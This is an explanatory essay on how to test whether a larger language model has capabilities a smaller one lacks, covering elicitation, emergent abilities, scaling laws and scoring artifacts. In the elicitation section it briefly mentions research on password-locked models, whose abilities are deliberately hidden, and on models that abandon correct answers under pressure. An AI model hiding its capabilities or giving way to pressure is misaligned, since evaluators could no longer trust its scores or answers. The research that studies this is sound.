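# Measuring whether a larger AI model has capabilities a smaller model lacks

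## What it means for a model to lack a capability

A large language model is a computer program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word. A model that predicts well enough can also answer questions, translate and write code. Most developers release their models in several sizes, and the larger ones tend to score higher on tests. Researchers disagree about whether the smaller model's lower score means that it lacks an ability, has less of it, or has it but fails to show it. Companies and governments need to know which is true, because they base decisions about releasing a model partly on claims that it cannot do certain dangerous things.

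Suppose a small model gets 0 of 100 questions right on some task and a large model gets 40. Luck does not explain the gap. A model with a true success rate of 3 per cent would get all 100 questions wrong about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the small model's true rate on questions like these is probably below 3 per cent, while the large model's is somewhere between 30 and 50 per cent. But these results come from one test, with one wording and one way of marking, and they don't show why the small model failed. It may have given right answers in a format that the marking program rejected. It may have continued the list of questions instead of answering them, as models trained only to predict text often do. Or it may be unable to do the task at all.

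### Four senses of "lacks"

In the weakest sense, the small model lacks a capability if it fails when given a standard prompt (the text a tester enters). One run with fixed wording and scoring is enough to establish this, and the small model's score of 0 out of 100 already does. Much of the published evidence is of this kind. Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were capabilities.

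A stronger claim is that the model fails even under the best elicitation within a stated budget. Elicitation is the effort a tester spends to get a model's best performance, here by trying other wordings, worked examples in the prompt, tools, and several attempts per question (pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds). The tester also needs a rule for which prompts count. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, allow a prompt that asks a model to imitate a professional translator, but rule out one that contains a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary supplies the ability being tested. They also point out that absence is hard to show this way, because a better prompt may exist that nobody has found. The claim is therefore limited to what was tried, such as "0 of 100 after two hundred prompts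 and fifty attempts per question", because saying that no prompt works would be a guess.

A stronger claim is that the model still fails after modest fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. The tester trains the model on some questions and tests it on others. Success is hard to interpret. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, count the fine-tuned model as a different model, because tuning and training differ only in amount. They treat success after a little fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Greenblatt and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability or adds one, except when the experimenter hid the ability on purpose. Failure is also inconclusive, since the examples may have been too few or too poor.

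The strongest claim is that a model of that size could not learn the task from the same training data, however long it trained. This claim is about a size and a design, while the other three are about one finished model. Testing it requires training the small model from scratch on the large model's data until it stops improving, and repeating this from several random starts. Training has to end at some point, so these runs can only show that performance has plateaued. A model might never learn a task from general text yet learn it from a thousand targeted examples, so this claim is stronger than the fine-tuning claim only if "the same training data" includes the fine-tuning examples.

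Writers do not always say which of these they mean. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering (directly changing the model's internal activity) brings it out, and "absent" if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. A model might therefore gain an "absent" capability from a short round of fine-tuning.

### Capability and performance

All of this depends on a distinction psychologists took from the linguist Noam Chomsky between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. A child may fail a test about other people's false beliefs because she did not understand the wording of the question. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a parallel case in which a base model (one trained only to predict text) may be unable to answer such a test in the required format but still assign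 a higher probability to the right ending than to the wrong one.

The problem probably affects small models more. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared demanding ways of testing an ability with simpler ones. To test word prediction, for example, they either asked the model in a prompt which word was likely to come next or read the probability of the right word directly from the model. Models generally did better with the simpler method, and in most of the model families they tested, the advantage was greater at smaller sizes. A standard prompt may therefore be a harder test for the small model than for the large one, which may explain part of the gap between 0 and 40.

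A capability is what a model can be brought to do with a stated level of effort, rather than what it did on one test. Harding and Sharadin offer a more exact account, which *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) later adopted. They propose that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as aimed at that task. To judge whether an output is aimed at the task, they check that it changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and otherwise stays the same. For example, if a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 but not when "+" becomes "plus". A model instructed to print 57 regardless of the question would also get the first sum right, but it would fail the check because it would still print 57 when 23 became 24.

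The large model's score of 40 needs the same scrutiny. Harding and Sharadin recount that BERT, an early Google model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores dropped on examples built to defeat the shortcuts. OpenAI's GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs. If the large model had seen the hundred questions during training and the small one had not, the 40-point gap is weak evidence that they differ in their ability to do the task.

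Researchers disagree about how to compare two models fairly. HELM, a broad benchmark from 2022, gave every model the same prompts and deliberately avoided tailoring the wording to each one, on the grounds that prompts are part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin object that identical conditions can handicap models unequally, and that each model should be tested in the conditions where it does best, provided its output is still aimed at the task. HELM's approach is reasonable for a customer who will type the same request into either product. But Harding and Sharadin have the better argument when the question is what the small model lacks, because using a prompt refined on the large model creates part of the gap that the test measures.

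A capability can also be partly present. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is absent, partially present or robustly present, and suggests stating the range of inputs over which it holds. For example, a model might reliably add two-digit numbers but never add five-digit numbers correctly. A yes-or-no verdict also needs a threshold. *The Master Key Hypothesis* counts a capability as present when the average score across questions and prompts stays above a baseline τ and survives small changes of wording. Two testers with the same measurements can therefore reach different verdicts if one sets τ at 1 per cent and the other at 10 per cent.

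### What "larger" changes

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a "larger" model normally means one with more parameters. At each step of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct token a little more probable. The loss is the average of −ln p over these predictions, where p is the probability the model gave the correct token. A single prediction contributes 0.69 if p was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth, so a lower loss is better. Training compute is the total arithmetic used in training, and a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. A seed fixes the random starting values and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in seed produce somewhat different models. A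 checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in a run.

People use "bigger model" for several different comparisons. A model with more parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, has also used more compute. A later checkpoint has used more compute with the same number of parameters. A newer release may differ in any respect, and can beat its predecessor while being smaller. Hu and Frank separate two of these comparisons, using 13 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters to study size and ten checkpoints of a single 7-billion-parameter model to study training time. The advantage of the simpler tests shrank both as models grew and as training continued, so a result about "weaker models" need not be about small ones.

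Released models rarely differ in size alone. Hu and Frank report that Google trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma on 2 trillion tokens and the 7-billion one on 6 trillion. By the rule of thumb, the larger Gemma used about ten times the compute, and the extra data accounts for nearly half of that increase on a logarithmic scale. In the OLMo family, the smaller model was trained on more data, with 3 trillion tokens for the 1-billion model and 2.5 trillion for the 7-billion one. Models also differ in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that post-training mostly changes how often a model attempts a task and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. A small model with heavy refusal training could therefore score 0 of 100 on a hacking test just because it refuses to attempt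 the tasks.

Small models are also often derived from large ones. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), Aamir and Bin Adil measured how well a model's internal activity distinguishes cases where it abandons a correct answer under pressure from cases where it keeps it, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the values were 0.63, 0.62 and 0.78 at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, which looks like a jump. In Meta's Llama family, they rose more gradually, from 0.57 to 0.66 to 0.71 at 1, 3 and 8 billion. But Alibaba trained each Qwen size separately, whereas Meta made the two small Llamas by pruning the 8-billion model (cutting parts out of it) and then distilling (training them to reproduce the outputs of the 8- and 70-billion models). The Llama values may be closer together partly because the small models inherited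 traits from the larger ones. Aamir and Bin Adil therefore don't treat the Llama models as independent evidence of the effect of size, and they claim a jump only for Qwen.

The cleanest comparison is between models trained on the same data. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each, and released 154 checkpoints of each model. If the 12-billion model can do something that the 70-million model cannot, differences in training data cannot explain it. They found one such difference between larger and smaller models after 65,000 training steps, 45 per cent of the way through, when models of 2.8 billion parameters and up began to do better on tasks whose key terms were frequent in the training data. This pattern was largely missing from the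 smaller models.

The Pythia models all trained on the same number of tokens, so the larger ones used more compute. Comparing checkpoints partly corrects for this. The 6.9-billion-parameter model had used about as much compute at step 56,000 as the 2.8-billion model had at the end of its run, step 143,000. These two copies match only roughly, because the larger model is partway through a schedule designed for the whole run. Other things also vary, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters), and with one run per size on each version of the data, the effect of a different seed is unknown. The 70-million model had generous training for its size, with more than 4,000 tokens per parameter against 25 for the largest, but its run stopped after 300 billion tokens like the others. Pythia's results can therefore show that a small model did not learn something in that run, but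 not that it lacks the capability in the strongest sense, that it could never learn it.

### Inside a transformer

Practically all current language models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of layers. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and sends it up the stack. That running list is the residual stream, and layers add to it without replacing it. Each layer has two kinds of working part. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. MLP neurons (for "multilayer perceptron") work on one position at a time, each responding to some pattern in the stream and adding its own contribution. For a single layer:

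stream after = stream before + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP neurons

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of token i. With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second token is the right answer, a test that accepts only the model's top choice marks the model wrong every time, even though the model gives the right answer a probability of 24 per cent. A hundred questions like that would produce the small model's score of 0.

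A larger model usually has more layers, more attention heads and a wider residual stream. The smallest Pythia model has 6 layers with 8 heads each, 48 heads in all, and a residual stream of 512 numbers. The largest has 36 layers with 40 heads each, 1,440 in all, and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers.

Researchers have interpreted or investigated a gap such as a small model scoring 0 and a larger one scoring 40 in four ways. Some hold that larger models acquire abilities that smaller ones do not have, which they call emergent abilities. Others hold that size changes only the degree of an ability, and that coarse scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden. A third group suspects that the test missed an ability the small model has, and expects better prompts, more attempts or a little fine-tuning to reveal it. The rest examine the networks themselves, for instance by ablation (removing or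 overwriting part of a network to see how the output changes).

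## The case that larger models learn things smaller ones do not

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and later work starts from this definition. When scores on a test of such an ability are plotted against training compute, they stay near chance over a wide range and then rise well above it. Results from the smaller models alone would give no reason to expect the rise.

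"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" reports that on three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models of about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models of 70 to 280 billion did much better. On a third test, about the meanings of words in context, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general architecture and 540 billion parameters. Failure at every size tested is therefore poor evidence that a type of model will never learn a task.

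The size thresholds shifted with training. GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters to beat guessing on MMLU, while DeepMind's Chinchilla, which had more training for its size, needed 70 billion. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note that Meta's LLaMA outscored GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters because it had more training text and better filtering. Wei and colleagues had warned that better data could lower a threshold. They also found, on six tasks, that the probability of the right answer rose across small models even while their scores stayed flat. The objection that coarse scoring creates the jumps starts from this finding.

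These curves show only that the small models of the time failed when given a standard prompt. A stronger case needs a reason why size should determine what a model learns.

### Skills learned one at a time

Average loss falls smoothly as models grow, which is hard to reconcile with abilities that appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of many small jumps. They suppose that knowledge and skill come in discrete units, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a unit or does not. Some units help with more predictions than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful first. If the unit in k-th place helps with a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then a model that has learned the first n units has a loss of

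L = L∞ + constant × n^(−α)

where L∞ is the loss that would remain after learning every unit. If each unit takes up the same number of parameters, a model twice the size holds twice as many units. The small model then lacks everything beyond its place in the order, and more training cannot help once it is full.

Under this model, a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in skills. Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 across six of the Pythia models. At that value, doubling the number of units would lower the removable part of the loss by only about 6 per cent (2^(−0.083) ≈ 0.94).

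They first tested the idea on artificial data by training small networks on 500 puzzles, some far more frequent than others. In each puzzle, the network had to tell whether a particular three bits out of 100 contained an odd or an even number of ones. Networks below roughly a certain size failed a given puzzle, and larger ones solved it. Larger networks solved more of the rare puzzles, but the average loss still fell smoothly as networks grew.

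The results for language were less clear-cut. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" reports the loss on each of about 10 million tokens for seven Pythia models, which have from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that convert tokens into numbers and back). On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several. Borrowing terms from genetics, the paper calls a token "monogenic" if predicting it depends on one unit of knowledge or skill, so that the loss improves at a single size. A "polygenic" token depends on many units, learned at different sizes, so the loss improves gradually. Benchmark scores would jump if the questions depended on one unit, or on several that models learn at about the same size, and would otherwise rise slowly.

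The abrupt curves are weak evidence for discrete units. Each model size had only one training run, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a sharp drop on a single token could be noise. Training with several seeds at each size would show whether the average across seeds also drops sharply. Among 10 million curves, some would look abrupt by chance. The theory can attribute any gradual curve to many units, so the gradual curves are not evidence for or against it. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything models learn is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

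The researchers also looked for the units directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by gradient, the change to the parameters that training on a given token would produce. Many of the 400 groups had a coherent theme, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the predicted 1.08, and the researchers put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. On the artificial puzzles, which had a known exponent of 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1. The agreement on language is therefore only rough.

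### What more data cannot fix

A small model that fails may just need more training. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, distinguish this case from one where the model is too small. They compare a smaller model with a large one trained with the best split of a fixed compute budget between parameters and data. Part of the large model's advantage is "learnable via data scaling" if the small model, trained the same way, has a higher loss, but its loss would fall below the large model's with unlimited data. It is "learnable via model scaling" if the small model's loss would stay more than a small margin ε above the large model's even with unlimited data.

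Their argument that the second case exists starts from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L₀ is the loss that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to training runs. With unlimited data the last term vanishes but A/N^α remains, so a model of a given size cannot get below a certain loss. Huang and colleagues take α to be about 0.46 and give a smaller exponent, 0.34, for how fast loss falls with size when compute is limited. They conclude from the larger exponent that size by itself lowers the loss a model can reach, so a small model leaves part of the data unlearned.

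The exponent of 0.34 is hard to reconcile with the formula. The best use of a fixed compute budget keeps the two terms in a constant ratio, so the removable loss should fall with the exponent α in both cases. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exponents being different. With α = 0.46 and their β of 0.51, the large model's removable loss is 1 + α/β ≈ 1.9 times the floor for its size. A model half as large has a floor only 1.4 times as high, so it could match the large model's loss with enough data. A model a tenth as large has a floor 2.9 times as high, so it could not match that loss with any amount of data. The cutoff is about a quarter of the large model's size.

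All of this extrapolates a fitted curve to infinite data, and Huang and colleagues note that power laws need not hold that far. The formula also fits less well when text is scarce and developers train on it repeatedly. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million tokens of distinct text. The formula implies that extra text lowers the loss equally at every size, but in their runs it helped larger models more. The formula's typical error was 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a formula derived from the quanta model and 0.008 for their refinement of that second formula. Their runs were small and were not designed to test the argument about floors. However, the two better-fitting formulas also give each size a floor that more text cannot lower, so the argument's most important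 premise holds under all three.

### Competition for space

A higher floor means that the small model leaves something unlearned, but an average loss does not identify what. Huang and colleagues therefore built a setting simple enough to solve exactly. A network receives a list of numbers and must produce the right output for one of several tasks. Each task depends on a set of features of the input, some stronger than others, and no two tasks share a feature. The network must squeeze every input through N numbers, its width, which all the tasks share. Leaving out a feature costs the network that feature's strength each time its task comes up. The average cost is therefore

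utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

and the network with the lowest total loss keeps the N features with the highest utility.

Suppose there are two tasks, one making up 95 per cent of the data and the other 5 per cent, and the j-th feature of each has strength 1/j². The six most useful features are:

| Rank | Feature | Calculation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first | 0.95 × 1 | 0.950 |
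| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 | 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 | 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 | 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 | 0.050 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 | 0.038 |

A network of width 4 keeps none of the rare task's features. At width 5 it keeps the first, which carries about 61 per cent of the task's total strength, so performance on the rare task jumps. It doesn't keep the second feature until width 10.

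The width-4 network has room for the rare task. If it trained on that task alone, it would learn four of the task's features, which make up 87 per cent of the total strength. It learns none of them in the mixture because four of the common task's features have higher utility. If the rare task made up 6 per cent of the data instead of 5, its first feature would have a utility of 0.060, just above the 0.059 of the common task's fourth, and the network would learn that rare-task feature.

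Complexity lowers a feature's utility much as rarity does, because a complex task spreads its strength over many features. A network may therefore learn a simple rare task before it finishes a complicated common one. Experiments with 32 tasks matched the rule closely. When each task had a single feature, a network of width N learned the N most frequent tasks almost exactly. Tasks that a network had failed to learn after 100,000 steps remained unlearned after a million.

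The utility rule describes where training ends up, but small networks do respond to rare examples along the way. They then lose what they gained, in a cycle that Huang and colleagues call an update-and-forget loop. Take a single neuron that has settled on the common task, and let θ be the small angle by which it leans towards the rare one. A rare example increases θ, and each common example multiplies it by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate. After G common examples in a row,

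θ after G steps ≈ θ at the start × e^(−2ηG)

With η = 0.01, the neuron keeps 82 per cent of the gain after 10 common examples, 14 per cent after 100 and almost nothing after 1,000. If the next rare example comes after 1,000 steps, the neuron starts again from almost zero.

A wider network escapes the loop because it has already learned the common tasks well. Training changes a network in response to its errors, so common examples that produce little error mostly don't change the features for the rare task. To test this, the researchers withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied the missing examples all at once, which kept the task's overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task each time and lost it before the next examples arrived, while wide networks retained enough to build on.

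### The same effect in language models

Real text does not come with labelled tasks and known frequencies, so Huang and colleagues added two invented tasks to ordinary training data. They gave each of 100 randomly chosen tokens a hidden value from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these tokens are followed by a third that shows whether the first has the lower value. In the addition task, the third token is the one whose value equals the sum of the first two values, dropping any hundreds. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs, half for training and half for testing. A model that only memorised the training pairs would fail the test, because it has to work out the hidden values.

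The models came in five sizes, nominally from 4 million to 4 billion parameters, and used the design and training code of the OLMo family. Each model trained on up to 210 billion tokens of the same public text in the same order. The number of planted examples varied from about a thousand per batch (the text a model processes in one training step) to one every ten batches. At one example per batch, a full run of 50,000 steps contains each training pair about ten times.

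Larger models learned the tasks even when examples appeared much less often in training than smaller models needed. On the addition task, only larger models given more frequent examples learned to handle unseen pairs. With one comparison example per batch, the smaller models at first improved along with the larger ones, then levelled off one after another. Larger models also did better at that frequency when the researchers matched the models for training compute, so their advantage was not simply due to using more of it. A hundred examples once every hundred batches produced a worse result than one example in every batch, although the total was the same.

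The models' internal activity followed the same pattern. In a model that had learned the comparison task, the researchers found a single direction in the first layer's residual stream that encoded the order of the hidden values. Swapping that part of the activity between two inputs changed the answer as expected 96 per cent of the time, so the model was using the order, not just storing it. For the addition task, they counted the periodic patterns that networks use for this kind of sum. Larger models and models that saw a task more often developed the relevant features sooner.

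The evidence about interference is more mixed. The researchers took the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task and measured how closely each batch's gradient matched the direction that would improve the task, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. When a batch contained planted examples, the similarity was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300-million one. In the 20-million model it varied widely from batch to batch, and ordinary text alone produced a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09, compared with almost exactly zero in the 1-billion model. Ordinary text was therefore disturbing the neurons that the small model needed for the task, although on average it pushed them slightly towards the task, if anything. The models' performance is better evidence of forgetting, since larger models kept more of their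 improvement after each time they saw planted examples.

These results support a claim about what models learn from a particular mixture of data. In the artificial setting, every network could have learned any of the tasks on its own. Among the language models, all sizes made similar progress on the comparison task when examples were frequent enough, so the small models' failure when examples were rare was not simply an inability to represent the task. A developer might teach a small model the task later by fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding more examples to the training data may be cheaper than building a larger model, and they point to existing training methods that reduce conflict between tasks.

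The small model may therefore acquire the capability after modest fine-tuning even if it lacks it in the strongest of the earlier senses, that a model of its size would not learn it from the same data however long it trained. The artificial networks come close to meeting that standard, because ten times more training made no difference. The evidence for the language models is weaker, because they levelled off within a single run of 50,000 steps.

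Natural skills may also behave differently from the planted ones. The theory assumes that tasks share no features, and the planted three-token sequences with secret values do have little in common with the rest of the training text. But a rare natural skill, such as converting an unusual unit of measurement, mostly combines common ones, such as multiplication and reading a question. A small model could learn such a skill more easily than the utility rule implies, because it would already have learned most of the necessary features for the common tasks.

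Huang and colleagues describe their language-model results as supporting evidence and their account as incomplete. Larger models can also represent more functions and learn more from each example, and either advantage could add to the one the researchers studied. The researchers did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models trained on far more data than usual. In the language models, they varied only how often a task appeared, because they had no good way to define the complexity of a natural task. Their claim about complex tasks therefore rests on the artificial setting.

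### Size or loss

Du and colleagues keep the idea of emergent abilities but define them by training loss instead of model size. They call an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. A small model could then match a larger one if it were trained enough to reach the same loss.

"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports the scores on 12 benchmarks of more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, all trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The main experiment followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of training. When scores were plotted against loss, the points for the three sizes fell on the same curve. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam, and English and Chinese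 versions of a set of mathematical word problems. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing (25 per cent on MMLU, where each question has four options) until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose.

Coarse scoring does not seem to explain the threshold on the two exams. Du and colleagues replaced the count of right answers with the probability the model gave to the right choice, which can rise by any amount, and improvement still began at about the same loss. A second continuous measure, the Brier score (the squared error of the model's probabilities), also improved sharply once loss fell below the threshold. The score had already been improving slowly at higher losses, but they point out that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance on the task.

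The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to the models in that study. Loss depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 is not comparable between model families. In data taken from Meta's published LLaMA curves, models of different sizes again mostly fell on one line. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model, which did worse than smaller models at the same loss early in training, perhaps because of how Meta smoothed the curves. It is also unclear why four such different benchmarks should share a threshold. If each depended on its own discrete units, the quanta model would not explain why they improve together, unless all four also needed the same unit or several that models learn at about the same time.

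The OLMo experiment tests the claim that equal loss means equal ability, although Huang and colleagues did not present it that way. They compared models of different sizes at the same loss on ordinary text. When the comparison task appeared 10 to 100 times per batch, models of all sizes did about equally well on it, as the loss account predicts. When it appeared once per batch, larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. Average loss is a poor guide to rare tasks because they contribute little to it. A small model that matches a larger one on loss will probably match it on common skills but may lack rare ones.

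## The case that the difference is one of degree

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in score that other researchers had called emergent came from how testers marked the answers. In their account, a larger model gets each token right slightly more often than a smaller one, and a test that accepts only perfect answers makes this gradual improvement look sudden.

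### All-or-nothing marking

Since the loss on a single token is −ln p, the chance of getting it right is p = e^(−loss). If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly towards 1. An exact-match test gives credit only when every token is right. For an answer of T tokens, if errors are independent,

chance of an exact match = p^T

average number of wrong tokens = T × (1 − p)

For an answer of ten tokens:

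| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.7 to 0.8 removes one wrong token on average from a ten-token answer, and so does raising it from 0.8 to 0.9. But exact match rises by 8 percentage points in the first case and 24 in the second. A researcher who tested only three models, with per-token accuracies of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.95, would see exact-match scores of 0, 3 and 60 per cent and might conclude that the largest model had learned something new. These scores assume that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they are not really independent, but the curves they derived from this assumption look much like the published ones.

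Multiple-choice tests produce jumps differently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark records only whether some continuous quantity has passed a threshold. Suppose three models of increasing size give the right option probabilities of 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28, and all three give the most likely wrong option 0.27. Only the largest model is marked correct. The score on a whole test jumps only if many questions cross their thresholds at about the same model size.

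Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four OpenAI models of the GPT-3 family, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the researchers counted exact matches, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. After they added more test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match score was above chance, and scores fell with answer length roughly as p^T predicts.

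"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, to study models that could not be queried directly. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that other researchers had compiled by hand, over 92 per cent appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice marking. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how often people used those two metrics overall. The paper also ran a more direct test on Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped with model size under multiple-choice marking, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which uses the model's probabilities.

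The researchers also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump, but not that a metric produced any particular published jump. Some published jumps may instead be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which gives a researcher about 88,000 combinations in which to find a sudden rise.

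Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric. The paper is more cautious, claiming that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it does not deny that language models can have emergent abilities.

### What a score of zero allows

Small tests add to the illusion. A test of 100 questions cannot record a score between 0 and 1 per cent, so a model with a low success rate will often score exactly 0. If the true rate is q, the chance of failing all n independent questions is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) ≈ −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

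95 per cent upper bound on q ≈ 3/n

A model that scores 0 out of 100 could still have a true success rate as high as 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For 0 out of 1,000, the limit is 0.3 per cent. If the answers are ten tokens long, a 3 per cent success rate corresponds to getting each token right about 70 per cent of the time, so the small model that scored 0 out of 100 could be that accurate on each token. A model that gets each token right half the time would answer about one question in a thousand correctly, and a tester would need some 3,000 questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed even once.

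The bound is also compatible with a true rate of zero, so it gives no reason to think that the small model can do the task. It applies only to the average over questions of the kind tested. That average would be the same for a model with a 3 per cent chance on every question and a model that always solves three questions in a hundred and never the rest.

### Placing models on one scale

If models differ by degree, it should be possible to measure how far apart they are on a common scale. Psychologists have long done this for people with item response theory, which estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Kearns uses a standard version of the formula:

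P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates stronger models from weaker ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. The chance of success rises with ability minus difficulty. With no guessing, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

Suppose a small model has an ability of 0 and a large one an ability of 3. On questions of difficulty 3.4, the small model succeeds 3 per cent of the time and the large one 40 per cent, a gap of 37 points. On easier questions, of difficulty −1, they succeed 73 and 98 per cent of the time, a gap of 25 points. On much harder ones, of difficulty 8, both succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, so the gap is less than 1 point. The main advantage of such a scale over raw scores is that the difference in ability stays at 3 throughout.

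The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Its method comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), who assumed an S-shaped relation between a model's general capability and its score on each benchmark, then worked backwards from the scores to estimate capability. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, an index of 125.8. Its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5, from August 2025. The scale has no natural zero, so these scores don't mean that GPT-6 Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that the index of Ho and colleagues correlates strongly with the logarithm of training compute.

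Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, built a scale to test whether emergent abilities are predictable. They collected scores on eight common benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. The first combination accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the variation, and the first three together accounted for about 97 per cent. Within each family, the first combination rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, though the same compute produced different levels of capability in different families.

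They then took four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, fitted an S-shaped curve to the weaker models' results, and predicted the stronger models' scores. The mean squared errors they report imply a typical error of 6 to 11 percentage points with the benchmark-based scale, and 11 to 35 points with training compute alone. Predictions they had published in advance also held up on newer models. For at least those four tasks, these results count against the claim that nobody could have predicted the rise in scores from smaller models.

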